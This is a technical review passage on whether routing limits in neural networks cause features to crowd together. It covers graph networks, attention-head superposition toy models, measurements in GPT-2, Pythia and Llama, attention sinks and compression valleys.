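H ≈ XΘ₀ + ÃXΘ₁ + Ã²XΘ₂ + Ã³XΘ₃.

X holds the input numbers, Ã is the normalised table of connections, and each Θ is a set of learned weights. The term with Ãᵏ carries information that arrives along walks of k steps. Detectors for triangles and squares must both build on these few terms, so they tend to point in similar directions. Nikolentzos, Chatzianastasis and Vazirgiannis (2025), in *What Do GNNs Actually Learn?*, also link walks of a specific length to the node vectors that some graph networks learn.

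Because X contains only one number per node, each Θ in the formula is a single row of 16 weights, and the sum can occupy at most four dimensions. The nonlinear functions can add more, but the network still had less independent information than 16 channels could hold. The four terms are also closely related, since all of them combine the degrees of nearby nodes.

Having only three layers also limits which shapes can be recognised at a node. A three-step walk can go round a triangle but not a larger cycle, so the other shapes have to be inferred from the distance to the anchor. In a pentagon, the anchor and its two neighbours in the cycle receive the same degree information within three steps as the corresponding nodes in a hexagon, provided the two anchors have the same surroundings outside the cycle, so no probe can tell these nodes apart. This explains some of the overlap between pentagons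 and hexagons, but not the overlap between triangles and squares, which three layers can in principle always distinguish. The distance limit is a form of routing limit, but it gives a node too little information rather than too much.

### Whether the probes created the overlap

A probe can also show overlap that comes from its training labels. *ICON decomposition* (2026) warns that an estimate for one concept can include the contribution of other concepts that occur with it. In *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) give the example of beards and neckties in photographs of celebrities. Both appear mostly in pictures of men, and the directions estimated for them are similar.

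To separate such directions, they added a penalty to the training of the probes, which did not alter the image networks themselves:

L = L_CAV + α‖CCᵀ − I‖².

L_CAV measures how well each direction represents its concept, the rows of C are the directions, and I is the identity matrix. The second term is zero when all the directions are perpendicular unit vectors, and α sets its weight. In two image networks, the directions became almost perpendicular while separating the concepts nearly as well as before. Probes can therefore overlap even when a network has separate directions for reading the concepts.

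In CONJUNCTION, however, if correlated labels caused the overlap, it would appear between different pairs. The graph generation procedure gives a correlation of about 0.47 between triangles and hexagons and between squares and pentagons. The correlation is about −0.33 between triangles and squares and between pentagons and hexagons, yet these were the pairs whose node-level directions most often coincided. For single nodes, the labels are mutually exclusive because no node belongs to two cycles.

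Each of the four node-level probes also has to separate its own shape from everything else, including the side branches and connecting paths, which belong to no cycle. Training therefore favours directions that point partly towards "in a cycle" for all four. Pertl and colleagues suggest that the network itself represents such a general property in the runs where all four directions coincide. Retraining the probes with the penalty would help to show whether the networks had directions that separate the shapes, though these would still be directions for reading the shapes rather than those along which the network writes them.

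### Mixing without a bottleneck

The GCN, GAT and GIN networks received the same graphs and had the same width and number of layers, but with mean pooling the share of runs with overlapping node features ranged from 44.4 to 87.8 per cent across the three types. Pertl and colleagues attribute the differences to how each type mixes messages from neighbouring nodes. GCN smooths over them, GAT can weight them selectively, and GIN adds them up and can then rearrange the channels with its extra MLP. GIN also does more computation in each layer, so mixing may not be the only reason.

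There is a mathematical basis for this view. Roth and Liebig (2023), in *Rank Collapse Causes Over-Smoothing and Over-Correlation in Graph Neural Networks*, analyse linear layers of the form ÃXW, with the same symmetric matrix Ã in each layer. Any set of node vectors is a sum of patterns over the graph, given by the eigenvectors of Ã. A layer multiplies each pattern by its eigenvalue, while the learned weights W act on all the patterns alike. After l layers, pattern i has therefore shrunk relative to the strongest one by a factor of

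(|λᵢ|/|λ₁|)ˡ.

With a ratio of 0.9, the weaker pattern keeps 73 per cent of its relative strength after three layers and about 0.5 per cent after 50. Eventually one pattern dominates, every channel becomes a multiple of it, and the node vectors all lie along a single direction. Widening the network cannot prevent this. *Towards Understanding and Avoiding Limitations of Convolutions on Graphs* (2026) extends the result to a broader class of message-passing networks. Since the collapse does not require a narrow passage in the graph, connections could cause crowding this way without a bottleneck. But the theorem describes very deep networks, and the networks in the CONJUNCTION experiment had only three layers.

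A measurement on another graph network suggests that three layers of message passing can substantially reduce effective rank. *When Graph-JEPA Learns the Wrong Thing* (2026) reports that the effective rank of the node vectors in an untrained network fell from between 42 and 59, depending on the type of node, to between 10 and 29 after three layers. The number of incoming connections did not explain the differences. Nodes of the type with the lowest rank had one incoming connection on average, while another type had about 119 and a rank of 26 to 34. If convergence of many messages were the main cause, the type with 119 connections should have had the lower rank. The study did not measure overlap between features.

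### Experiments that change the connections

Existing studies either change the connections or measure the angles between features, but not both. Mishayev and colleagues, for example, varied the number of sources behind a central node but did not measure the angles.

*Effective Resistance Rewiring* kept the width at 16 or 64 channels, depending on the dataset, and changed 1 to 15 per cent of the connections. It tested for over-smoothing by comparing the vectors of nodes in the same class and in different classes. Better connections could help information arrive from distant nodes, but they could also make node vectors mix faster in deep networks. An experiment on crowding would have to separate these two effects, because the first might reduce overlap and the second might increase it.

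Tori, Bini and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Graph Neural Network Activation Patterns Through Graph Topology*, tested a three-layer graph transformer on graphs in which a single connection joined two clusters of four nodes. The model had to carry 16 random numbers across this bottleneck, from a node in one cluster to a node in the other. The researchers then added one or three clusters, each sending an irrelevant signal into the target's cluster. The test error was 0.28 without them, 0.29 with one and 0.22 with three, so the extra sources did no clear harm. In three of four comparisons, the middle layer gave the useful connection more attention than the irrelevant ones. However, the irrelevant signals were the same in every graph, which made them easy to ignore, and the study did not measure feature directions.

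A direct test could combine these designs by sending the same facts through either one central node or several. Each source would connect to only one central node, so that the several nodes carry different information. If a bottleneck causes crowding, the feature directions should lie closer together with one central node than with several, even when that one node has enough channels for all the facts.

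### From graph networks to transformers

The results show that a network that mixes information from several places can perform well while leaving features overlapping, even when it has room to separate them. This is not specific to graphs, but the amount of overlap is harder to generalize to transformers. A token starts with a vector of hundreds or thousands of learned numbers rather than a single node degree, and its position helps distinguish it from identical tokens elsewhere. Attention heads can also select their sources by content. Roth and Liebig show that a sum of several mixing operations, each with its own connections and weights, can avoid the collapse they describe. Multi-head attention has this form, so their theorem for a single fixed mixing matrix does not directly apply to it.

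*Capacity-Controlled Global Attention for Graph Transformers* (2026) argues that attention's averaging confines each head's output to few dimensions, and that adding parameters would not help. The ordinary rank of a head's output AV, where A is the attention weights and V is the values, cannot exceed the rank of A. But this limit applies to each input separately. If a head attends to only two tokens in each text, its outputs within that text span at most two dimensions, but those dimensions can differ between texts and together fill the head's output space. Feature directions describe what a model does across many texts, so low rank within each text does not imply that these directions overlap.

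The short-walk explanation may transfer to language models more readily than the bottleneck one. In a language model, "inside quotation marks" and "inside brackets" both depend on finding an opening mark that has not been closed. A model might compute them from much of the same information and represent them in similar directions, even if its heads had capacity to spare. Overlap between features that pass through the same head is therefore weak evidence of a bottleneck unless the features also depend on different information.

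## Limited attention heads: capacity theory, toy models and measurements

Attention heads are the narrowest routes in a transformer. Features that share a head's short value vector and single set of attention weights might end up sharing directions too. Researchers have calculated how much a layer's heads can store, built toy models with too few heads, and looked for shared heads in trained language models.

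### Where heads can run short

Each attention head is narrower than the residual stream, but in Pythia-160M and Llama-3.1-8B the combined output of a layer's heads is exactly as wide as the stream. Each layer of Pythia-160M has 12 heads of 64 dimensions, and each layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 32 heads of 128, according to *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The models' residual streams have 768 and 4,096 dimensions, respectively.

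A model can overcome the limit on head width by having several heads attend to the same token, but that leaves fewer attention patterns for other tokens. Suppose a position needs 256 independent features of one earlier token. A single 64-dimensional head cannot keep them all orthogonal. By the Welch bound, at least one pair will have a cosine of 0.11 or more. Four heads could carry the features separately, but all four would have to attend to that token.

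A shortage could cause sharing in four different places:

- **Queries and keys.** The features that determine where a head attends share its key dimensions.
- **Values.** The features that a head moves share its value dimensions.
- **Across heads.** Several heads jointly perform one operation, and each head takes part in several operations. Researchers call this attention-head superposition.
- **The residual stream.** Feature directions overlap in the vector that every layer reads. This is feature crowding in the sense used so far.

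Sharing in one of these places doesn't imply sharing in another. For example, two attention heads can split a task while all feature directions in the residual stream stay orthogonal.

### How many relations a layer can store

*A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* models a layer whose queries and keys must store m′ relations among m items, where each relation is a rule that one item should attend to another. Given any selection of the items, the layer must find all the related pairs among them. The limited resource is the total key dimension D_K, the number of heads multiplied by the key dimension of each head.

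A counting argument gives the minimum budget. In a residual stream of width d, the query and key matrices contain 2dD_K numbers. If each has b useful bits, the layer has at most about 2^(2bdD_K) different settings, and it needs a different one for every possible set of relations. The required budget therefore grows at least as fast as

(m′/d) · log(m²/m′).

For example, there are about 2^5,340 ways to choose 512 relations among 512 items. With 64-dimensional vectors, the layer needs at least 42 key dimensions if each number holds one useful bit, and at least 21 if each holds two.

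*A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* also reports experiments in which every item had exactly one target. As the budget grew, the trained layers went from failure to success within a narrow range. The smallest budget that worked was close to

D_K = 1.19 · (m log m)/d.

With natural logarithms, this gives 59 key dimensions for 512 items in 64 dimensions, and half as many if the width doubles.

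The way the budget is divided matters as well. Attending to several places at once is the usual reason given for having several heads, but here each item had only one target, and several small heads still did much better than one large one. The explanation is interference. When items outnumber dimensions, their vectors overlap, so a query for one item also partly matches the keys of others. In the paper's construction, the correct match has a score of about d_k, the key dimension of one head, while the largest source of noise is about

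(B/d) · √(d_k log m),

where B is the number of items the head serves. To keep the noise below the signal, d_k has to grow with (B/d)² log m. If one head serves all 512 items in 64 dimensions, B/d is 8 and the head needs about 64 log m key dimensions, leaving out a constant. Eight heads that serve 64 items each need about log m apiece, or 8 log m in total. This comparison covers only one way of building the heads, so a cleverer single-head design could exist.

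The advantage persisted in a more realistic test, which used a full transformer layer and GPT-2's vectors for 6,144 common tokens. During training, the model had to learn a fixed partner for each token. It then received a query token and 16 pairs of tokens, with each pair added together into a single vector. The correct answer was the token paired with the query's partner, so one position always held everything the model needed. With 256 or more key dimensions in a single head, some training runs failed completely and the rest stalled at about 81 per cent accuracy. Models that split a total of 512 key dimensions among several heads came close to perfect accuracy.

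None of these results shows crowding despite ample width. GPT-2's vectors have 768 dimensions, one for every eight tokens in the test. When every item has its own dimension, one head is enough in the one-target case if its number of key dimensions is proportional to log m. The same pattern appeared in a value-retrieval test with 64 items, where one head failed with 16-dimensional vectors but was competitive with 32-dimensional ones. The results also reverse the causal direction in the routing explanation, because overlap in the residual stream created the need for more heads. The heads could not have caused the overlap, since the experiments kept the item vectors fixed.

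The counting argument still allows queries and keys to run short of capacity in a wide stream, because the number of key dimensions required depends on the number of relations as well as the number of items. Suppose there are 1,000 items in 1,000 dimensions, with one useful bit per number. Storing 1,000 relations takes at least about six key dimensions. Storing 50,000, an average of 50 per item, takes at least about 143, more than the 128 that two 64-dimensional heads provide. The heads can therefore be too small to store all the rules about which items attend to which, even when the stream has room to give each item its own perpendicular direction.

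### The skip-trigram task

The first toy model of attention-head superposition appeared in the May 2023 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*. It used skip-trigrams, which are rules of the form "if A appeared earlier and the current token is B, predict C". The researchers trained small one-layer transformers on random sequences in which certain skip-trigrams appeared more often than chance.

The researchers chose rules that a single head cannot combine. For example, a 0 followed later by a 1 might predict 4, while a 0 followed later by a 2 predicts 5. A head that attends to the 0 copies the same information whether the current token is 1 or 2, because the value vector depends only on the source. The researchers called such rules "OV-incoherent", after the output and value matrices that determine what a head writes. When there were more of these rules than heads, the trained models spread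 each rule over at least two heads. The researchers concluded that the models were storing more operations than they had heads, much as a layer can store more features than it has dimensions.

Two months later, the July issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023) described a much simpler solution. Two heads are enough for a large number of these rules:

| Earlier 0? | Current token | Head A, attending to the current token | Head B | Combined effect |
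|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 1 | Raises 4 | Attends to the 0 and adds nothing | Predicts 4 |
| Yes | 2 | Raises 5 | Attends to the 0 and adds nothing | Predicts 5 |
| No | 1 | Raises 4 | Attends to the 1 and lowers 4 equally | No preference |
| No | 2 | Raises 5 | Attends to the 2 and lowers 5 equally | No preference |

Head A always makes its prediction as if there had been a 0, and head B cancels the prediction if there wasn't. Another rule of the same kind adds one more entry to what each head writes, without requiring another head. The number of rules was therefore a poor measure of how many heads the task required. Anthropic's researchers were no longer certain that "attention head superposition" was the best description of their example.

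The trained models did not divide the work this neatly, as each head handled a subset of the rules. But if two heads are enough for the task, a messy division among several heads is not evidence that the model had too few. The residual stream probably had enough dimensions as well, since the models used trivial embeddings, which would normally mean that each token has its own dimension.

Gated attention blocks are designed to undo this kind of sharing. A gated block has more heads than the attention layer it replaces and is trained to produce the same output. For each head and each pair of positions, a learned gate between 0 and 1 controls how much information passes, and a penalty discourages several heads from opening their gates for the same pair. In one four-head toy model with five OV-incoherent rules, four of the rules each relied on a single head and the fifth was spread over all four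 heads. After training, a gated block with eight heads had each rule in its own head. This shows that these rules can be separated if there are enough heads, but it provides little evidence about whether a shortage of heads caused the sharing, since two heads would have been enough for all five rules. The penalty applies only within one layer, so it cannot remove sharing between heads in different layers.

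### A task that depends on two earlier tokens

A later toy task avoids the trick with the cancelling head. Each sequence ends in 0 and contains two tokens from 1 to 4, which may be the same, along with irrelevant higher numbers. The model has to report which two appeared, so there are ten possible answers. For the sequence 7, 4, 10, 3, 0, the answer is "3 and 4". The task is difficult because what a head should write when it attends to the 4 depends on a token it is not attending to. The final token does not add to the difficulty, since it is always 0.

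Trained models with two heads usually solved the task by ranking the tokens in opposite orders. In one model, the first head attended to the first available token in the order 1, 4, 3, 2, and the second head used the order 2, 3, 4, 1. If the sequence contains 3 and 4, the first head attends to the 4. This means there is no 1 in the sequence, so the head can support "4 and 4", "3 and 4" and "2 and 4" but not "1 and 4". The second head attends to the 3 and supports "3 and 3", "3 and 4" and "1 and 3". Only the right answer, "3 and 4", has support from both heads.

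This meets part of the objection to the skip-trigram task. However, one head is enough here too, provided it has at least four dimensions, even though the heads appear to cooperate. That head can attend equally to both relevant tokens, which averages the points they give each answer. Each token gives 2 points to every answer that contains it once and 3 points to the answer that contains it twice. With a 3 and a 4 in the sequence, "3 and 4" scores 2, "3 and 3" and "4 and 4" each score 1.5, and anything else scores at most 1. With two 3s, "3 and 3" scores 3 and the next-best answers score 2.

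Two-head models still favored the opposite rankings when each head had five dimensions, so lack of room did not force the heads to cooperate. The case for a bottleneck is stronger with one-dimensional heads, which cannot hold four tokens in separate directions. Two such heads also solved the task perfectly. Their narrow value channel rules out the simple solution, so the model has to rely on what each head's choice of token implies about the rest of the sequence. The residual stream was hardly short of room, with 11 dimensions for 12 tokens. The overlap lay inside the heads and between them, and nothing in the experiment indicates that features moved closer together in the stream.

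### Five operations in two heads

The January issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes a cleaner case of too few heads. The researchers created five artificial attention operations, each with a random attention pattern Aᵢ and a matrix Wᵢ that determines what information it moves. Most entries in Aᵢ and Wᵢ were zero. The target output was the sum of all five operations applied to random token vectors X, followed by ReLU. They trained a model to reproduce this output with only two heads, each a weighted mixture of the five operations.

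The arithmetic is almost the same as for features. Let mᵢ be the pair of numbers that gives operation i's weight in each head. The same weights mix the patterns and the matrices, so the two heads together compute, before ReLU,

Σᵢⱼ ⟨mᵢ, mⱼ⟩ AᵢXWⱼ.

The terms where i and j are equal are the operations the model is supposed to perform. The other terms are interference, in which information from the places one operation attends to passes through another operation's matrix. No more than two vectors in a plane can all be perpendicular to each other, so with five operations some interference is inevitable. The researchers found the trained model's arrangement of the five vectors strongly reminiscent of the geometry in *Toy Models of Superposition*.

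Of the toy models, this one is the best evidence that a shortage of heads can by itself cause sharing. The token vectors were random numbers that the model did not have to compress, so width played no part. But the overlap is between operations, and the mᵢ are not directions in the residual stream. The setup also made sharing easier than it would be in a transformer, because the model received the five attention patterns ready-made, whereas a real head has to produce its pattern from queries and keys and can only give positive weights. Sparsity was also essential, and the researchers tended not to see superposition when the matrices Wᵢ were dense.

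### Operations spread over heads in language models

He et al. looked for such operations in trained models. They replaced each attention layer with thousands of very small heads, each writing along a single direction, and trained these to reproduce the layer's output with only a few active per token. In Pythia-160M, about 6,000 small heads replaced the 12 original heads in each layer, with 64 active per token. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 32,000 replaced the original 32, with 128 active.

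About 25 per cent of the learned units were spread over several of the original heads. One of these units responds when "you" is likely to come next because it followed the current word earlier in the text. Two heads in the sixth layer of Pythia-160M contribute almost equally to this unit. Both are induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that came after it.

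Two heads that do the same kind of work may both contribute to a unit even if neither is short of capacity. They could be redundant, or training may not have favoured concentrating the work in one of them. Interference between unrelated units caused by sharing heads would be better evidence of a shortage, but the 25 per cent figure does not measure it. With thousands of units and 12 heads, many units must share a head, but a 64-dimensional head can move 64 things along perpendicular directions if they all follow the same attention pattern.

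The researchers also partly choose the number of units, and most of the small heads were never active. A unit does not always correspond to a whole fact. Given "36+62=", Llama-3.1-8B uses three units to move the first number to the final position. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 fits all three. Counting units as features would therefore give three features for one number.

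Sparse autoencoders give similar evidence. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* (2024) applied them to the combined output of a layer's heads, and He and colleagues cite its results as evidence that several heads jointly produce single features. In another example, published on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, the heads in one group all promote basketball words when a basketball feature is active, baseball words for a baseball feature and tennis words for a tennis feature. This is at least as likely to be one operation spread over several heads, retrieving words associated with a sport, as three operations squeezed into one set of heads.

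Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic tried to measure how much it matters that features can be shared across attention heads in *Progress on Attention* (2025), which they describe as preliminary. They trained a 100,000-feature replacement for one attention layer in an 18-layer model. Each feature moves between positions using its own weighted combination of the layer's attention patterns. They then restricted each feature to a single head. At the same level of error, the restricted version usually needed two to four times as many active features, and more of its features attended between seemingly unrelated tokens.

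The team took this as moderate evidence for attention-head superposition. But the unrestricted version is more flexible than any real head because its weights can be negative. A common type of feature attended to the current token and subtracted the previous one, which would require two real attention patterns. Some of the advantage may therefore come from comparing tokens rather than from packing many operations into few heads.

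Sharing may also extend across layers. Jermyn and colleagues trained one sparse autoencoder on the value vectors of two layers together and compared it with separate autoencoders for each layer. The joint autoencoder needed about half as many active features for the same error. Some of this gain would appear even if neither layer were crowded, because a joint dictionary can use one entry instead of two to describe information that both layers carry.

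These methods take the attention patterns as given, so they don't explain why a head attends where it does. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains those patterns through interactions between features.

### Feature pairs that share a singular vector

Queries and keys are easier to analyse in a toy model, where researchers can see the features. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, added an attention head to the autoencoder from *Toy Models of Superposition*. The head computes an attention score from a query vector r and a key vector s:

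rᵀΩs = Σₖ σₖ(r · uₖ)(vₖ · s), where Ω = W_QᵀW_K.

The right-hand side is a singular value decomposition, which splits the head into at most H separate tests, where H is the number of key dimensions. Each test checks for one direction uₖ in the query and another direction vₖ in the key. Franco and colleagues trained such a head to attend when particular pairs of features were present, one in the query and the other in the key.

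When the number of pairs did not exceed H, each pair normally ended up with its own test. When there were more, the head spread the overlap unevenly. In a head with five key dimensions and between five and ten pairs, the most important pairs kept their own tests and the least important ones shared the weakest test. With eight pairs, for example, four would have separate tests and four would share the fifth.

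Sharing a test leads to false matches. Suppose one pair links a closing bracket to an opening bracket, and another links a closing quotation mark to an opening one. If both pairs use the same test, a closing bracket also matches an opening quotation mark. When four pairs share a test, 16 combinations match, but only four are correct.

These experiments had fewer dimensions than features, with 20 features in 10 dimensions or 40 in 20. But the head's limit caused the merging, because the merging began once the number of pairs exceeded H. The features overlapped in the queries and keys but need not have overlapped in the residual stream. A vector midway between four perpendicular directions has a cosine of 0.5 with each, so four features can share a singular vector and remain perpendicular to one another.

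In the same toy model, the 20 features formed ten pairs of opposite directions when there was no head. When the head had to attend on the basis of two of the features, those two became perpendicular to all the others, which left 18 features to share the remaining eight dimensions. Routing changed the angles in the stream by separating the features that the head used and crowding the rest.

It is uncertain whether trained language models reach the limit. Franco and colleagues examined heads that GPT-2 and Pythia-160M use to identify who receives something, for example when Simon and Andrew are together and Simon gives away a ball. In the Pythia heads, one to four of the 64 possible tests were typically enough to account for the attention to a token, and most GPT-2 heads also needed only a few. This leaves much of a head's capacity unused on any one input, although the same head may use other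 tests on other texts.

Results from He et al. suggest the opposite. Their replacement heads performed noticeably worse with fewer key dimensions, particularly when they had fewer than the original heads. However, 64 small heads shared each set of queries and keys in Pythia-160M, and 128 did in Llama-3.1-8B, so this does not mean that any single operation needs all the dimensions.

### From the head to the residual stream

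The algebra of a head gives some reason to doubt that narrow heads push features together at the positions they read from. Let the columns of a matrix F be the feature directions in the residual stream. The attention scores between all pairs of features are then FᵀΩF, which has rank at most H whatever the directions are, so moving features closer together cannot let the head make more than H independent comparisons. Overlap in the stream doesn't help the head move features either. If the features are perpendicular there, W_V can already map them to any arrangement that fits into the value vector, including an overlapping one, so a head that needs to superpose features can do so internally.

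Limited attention heads could still cause feature crowding indirectly. If a head merges two features and no other component distinguishes them, overlap between them in the residual stream does not raise the loss, so training creates no pressure to remove it. Franco and colleagues' toy model would not show this effect, because its loss also penalizes errors in reconstructing each feature.

Routing can crowd features at the position that receives a head's output, even when the residual stream is wide enough to hold them separately. Suppose a 64-dimensional head has to move 100 independent features into a 768-dimensional residual stream. The head can write only within a 64-dimensional subspace, so the copies must overlap there even if the other 704 dimensions are empty. If few of the features are active at once, a later MLP could move them into separate directions, but until then every layer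 reads them with interference.

This would happen in a trained model only if later layers used more than 64 independent features from the same head and no other head attended to the same tokens and carried some of those features. None of the measurements above establishes that both conditions hold. Franco and colleagues' counts describe where heads attend, not how much information they move, and the work on shared heads counts the heads that contribute to a feature, not the features in a head's value vector.

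Researchers could look for this bottleneck in an existing model. They could identify features that a particular head moves, remove them to check that later layers depend on them, and calculate each feature's direction before the head (wᵢ) and after it (W_OW_Vwᵢ). If the features are nearly perpendicular at the source but overlap at the destination, that would suggest the head is the cause. If they already overlap at the source, the cause must lie earlier in the network or in the data.

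## Long contexts: what is seen inside language models

If routing causes crowding, features should interfere more as a text gets longer, especially at positions that relay information to later tokens. A trained model's feature directions are largely fixed, so the added interference would come from more features being active at one position. A model trained on long texts could have different feature directions from one trained on short texts. Most of the available evidence does not measure either effect directly. It concerns how well models handle long lists, where their heads attend, how many dimensions their vectors occupy and how much text a single vector can store.

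### A crowded channel in GPT-2

The observation closest to crowding under load comes from GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with a 768-dimensional residual stream. *Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) studied how the model's attention heads send signals to heads in later layers. Given "Ruth and Omar went out, and Ruth gave a ticket to", the model should continue with "Omar". A "mover" head copies one of the names to the output, and several earlier "inhibition" heads steer it away from the repeated name, "Ruth".

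The researchers used singular value decomposition to split each inhibition head into 64 components, each of which writes along a single direction in the stream. To find out which components the mover head reads, they calculated

CS(W₁, W₂) = ‖W₁W₂‖ / (‖W₁‖ ‖W₂‖),

where W₁ describes what a component writes and W₂ contains the mover head's combined query and key weights. In most of the heads one or two components stood out, and in one head the top score was five standard deviations above the average. Deleting the top component of a single head generally weakened the mover head's preference for the right name by 7 to 14 per cent. The signal concerned order, not the names themselves. Pushing a head's output one way along the direction made the mover head avoid the first name, and pushing it the other way made it avoid the second.

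Merullo and colleagues then tested this channel with longer lists. Each prompt named between 3 and 20 objects, then repeated all but one of them in a different order, and the model had to supply the missing one. They set the main components of three inhibition heads to thousands of combinations of values and recorded which object the mover head attended to most. With a short list, this three-dimensional space divided into neat wedges, one for each place in the list. Each extra object added a wedge, and at about nine or ten objects the wedges became small and began to break up.

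An idealised version shows why this would cause errors. Suppose the places in a list correspond to directions spaced evenly around a circle, and the mover head's query points exactly at the right one. With four objects, the neighbouring places score zero. With six, they score half as much as the right one, with ten, 81 per cent as much, and with 20, 95 per cent. The right place still scores highest, but a small error in the query is enough to make the head select a neighbour instead.

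This seems to fit the bolder reading of the routing explanation, since the signals share three dimensions of a 768-dimensional stream. But position in a list is arguably one feature with many values, like the city coordinates in Prieto and colleagues' experiment, and neighbouring values of one quantity normally have similar vectors. The number of dimensions is also partly the researchers' choice. They left out a fourth inhibition head because it had little effect and because three dimensions are easier to plot.

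Each head has 64 components and mainly uses one or two of them for this signal, so the heads had unused capacity. Training left the channel narrow, perhaps because ordinary text rarely requires a model to track the order of ten objects.

The model also did not use the channel's full capacity. When the researchers moved the three components into the region for the correct object, accuracy on three-object lists rose from 64 to 86 per cent. On eight-object lists it reached about 51 per cent, roughly the unmodified model's accuracy on four-object lists. This intervention requires knowing the answer, so it is not a practical remedy, but it shows that many errors occurred because the components were at the wrong point in the space. The gains shrank for longer lists, which is consistent with a limit on the channel itself.

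### Retrieving one item among many

A model that retrieved facts only by their position in a list would have trouble with any long list. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) describes the positional account as the prevailing view of how models retrieve paired items and proposes two alternatives, a lexical mechanism and a reflexive one. Suppose a prompt states that the red box holds a key, the blue box holds a coin and the green box holds a ring, and ends with a question about what the blue box holds. A positional mechanism identifies the blue box as part of the second pair and retrieves that pair's object. A lexical mechanism finds the pair containing "blue box" and outputs its object. A reflexive mechanism uses a pointer to the word "coin" itself, which works only if that word occurs in the text.

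These mechanisms would respond differently to a longer list. A positional index has to distinguish more places, and if it occupies only a few dimensions, their representations move closer together. A lexical lookup can use the directions that already represent "blue" and "box" and leave each pair where it occurs in the text. The load on each position then stays the same however many pairs there are, although the head still has to pick the right pair from more candidates. The reflexive mechanism depends on an earlier step that finds the pointer, so a crowded index could cause errors there too.

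Falling accuracy on long lists is therefore weak evidence of crowding. The positional index may have become too fine, several pairs may share words and so confuse the lexical lookup, or the model may be biased toward certain positions. GPT-2 strongly tended to name the last object in the list, whether or not it was correct.

### Attention sinks and reduced mixing

Many heads in large models fetch almost nothing most of the time. They direct most of their attention to the first token, which is often a special start-of-text marker with no content of its own. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, found that almost 80 per cent of the attention in Llama 3.1 405B went to this marker in a typical prompt.

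They explain this attention to the first token as a way to limit over-mixing, the blurring of token vectors through repeated averaging. A head's attention weights must sum to one, so a head cannot switch itself off when it has no useful information to move. It can get nearly the same result by attending to a token with a very short value vector, which adds almost nothing to the residual stream. One head in Gemma 7B works this way, attending sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe and otherwise to the first token. Of the value vectors the researchers measured in the prompt, the first token's was the shortest and the apostrophe's was the longest.

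To test the wider claim, they changed one word of a prompt, for example "greatest" to "best", and measured how far the change spread through Gemma's vectors. It spread much further when they removed the initial marker, but removing the marker may also disrupt the model in other ways. In a separate experiment, they trained small models in which the marker always came first. Removing it raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56, which is a general breakdown and not just extra mixing.

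Their training experiments are better evidence. They trained models of about 120 million parameters on equal amounts of text, cut into contexts of different lengths. Sinks hardly formed in the models with 128-token contexts and became much more common as the context grew, while all the models reached similar losses. When models were trained without the marker, the sink formed on whatever token came first.

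Sinks are also more common in larger Llama 3.1 models. In the table, a head is a strong sink if it gives the first token at least 80 per cent of its attention on average.

| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | Strong sinks | Remaining heads per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 32 | 46% | 17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80 | 64 | 73% | 17 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 | 128 | 78% | 28 |

The last column is an average calculated from the other figures. The largest model has four times as many heads per layer as the smallest, but fewer than twice as many that are not strong sinks. Its residual stream is also four times as wide, so it has fewer heads that are not strong sinks relative to its width. The comparison understates what the heads can carry, because a head that is usually idle can become active on particular texts. Still, it suggests that training creates a bottleneck, since the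 architecture provides many more heads than the model normally uses to mix tokens.

In the simplest version of the routing explanation, each position receives information from more sources as the context grows, but models trained on longer contexts seem to learn to mix less. If attention sinks keep the extra information out, the number of features at a position need not grow with the text. Sinks could also help keep features apart, though Barbero and colleagues measured attention and how changes spread between tokens, not the angles between features.

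Researchers disagree about how much models need sinks. Barbero and colleagues suggest that sinks may be necessary for capable long-context models. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, found that they could suppress sinks without making a model worse at predicting text. They think sinks depend mainly on the number of dimensions in the attention space and the lengths of the training contexts, and that sinks bias some heads toward nearby words. Both groups agree that longer training contexts matter. But if models do equally well without sinks, either over-mixing is less of a threat than Barbero and colleagues believe or models can control it another way.

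### Low entropy in the middle layers

Another finding seems at first to show crowding directly. In the middle layers of many language models, the vectors of all the tokens in a text appear to collapse into very few directions, even though the residual stream is thousands of dimensions wide. Researchers call this a compression valley. They measure it by putting the token vectors into the rows of a matrix X and calculating its singular values σⱼ. The matrix entropy is

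H(X) = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ, where pⱼ = σⱼ² / Σₖ σₖ².

Entropy is high when the vectors spread evenly over many directions and close to zero when one direction dominates. The formula resembles the effective rank that Pertl and colleagues used, except that it squares the singular values and applies to token vectors rather than feature directions.

*Variable-Width Transformers* (2026) reports that normalised entropy fell almost to zero in the middle layers of its baseline model. The paper interprets this valley as a collapse into a "highly degenerate, low-rank subspace" despite the large width. If the ordinary tokens collapsed in this way, their features would have to share a few dimensions, and crowding would be unavoidable.

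But a single very long vector is enough to produce the same reading. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, traced the valley to massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few dimensions of a few tokens' vectors, most often the first token's. Let M be the squared length of the first token's vector and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. They prove that the dominant direction's share is at least

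p₁ ≥ (M + αR) / (M + R).

The term α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how closely the other vectors align with the first. Even if α is 0, a large enough M pushes p₁ towards 1 and the entropy towards 0. In the measured models, αR was small compared with M in the compressed layers, so the length of the first vector accounted for nearly all the effect.

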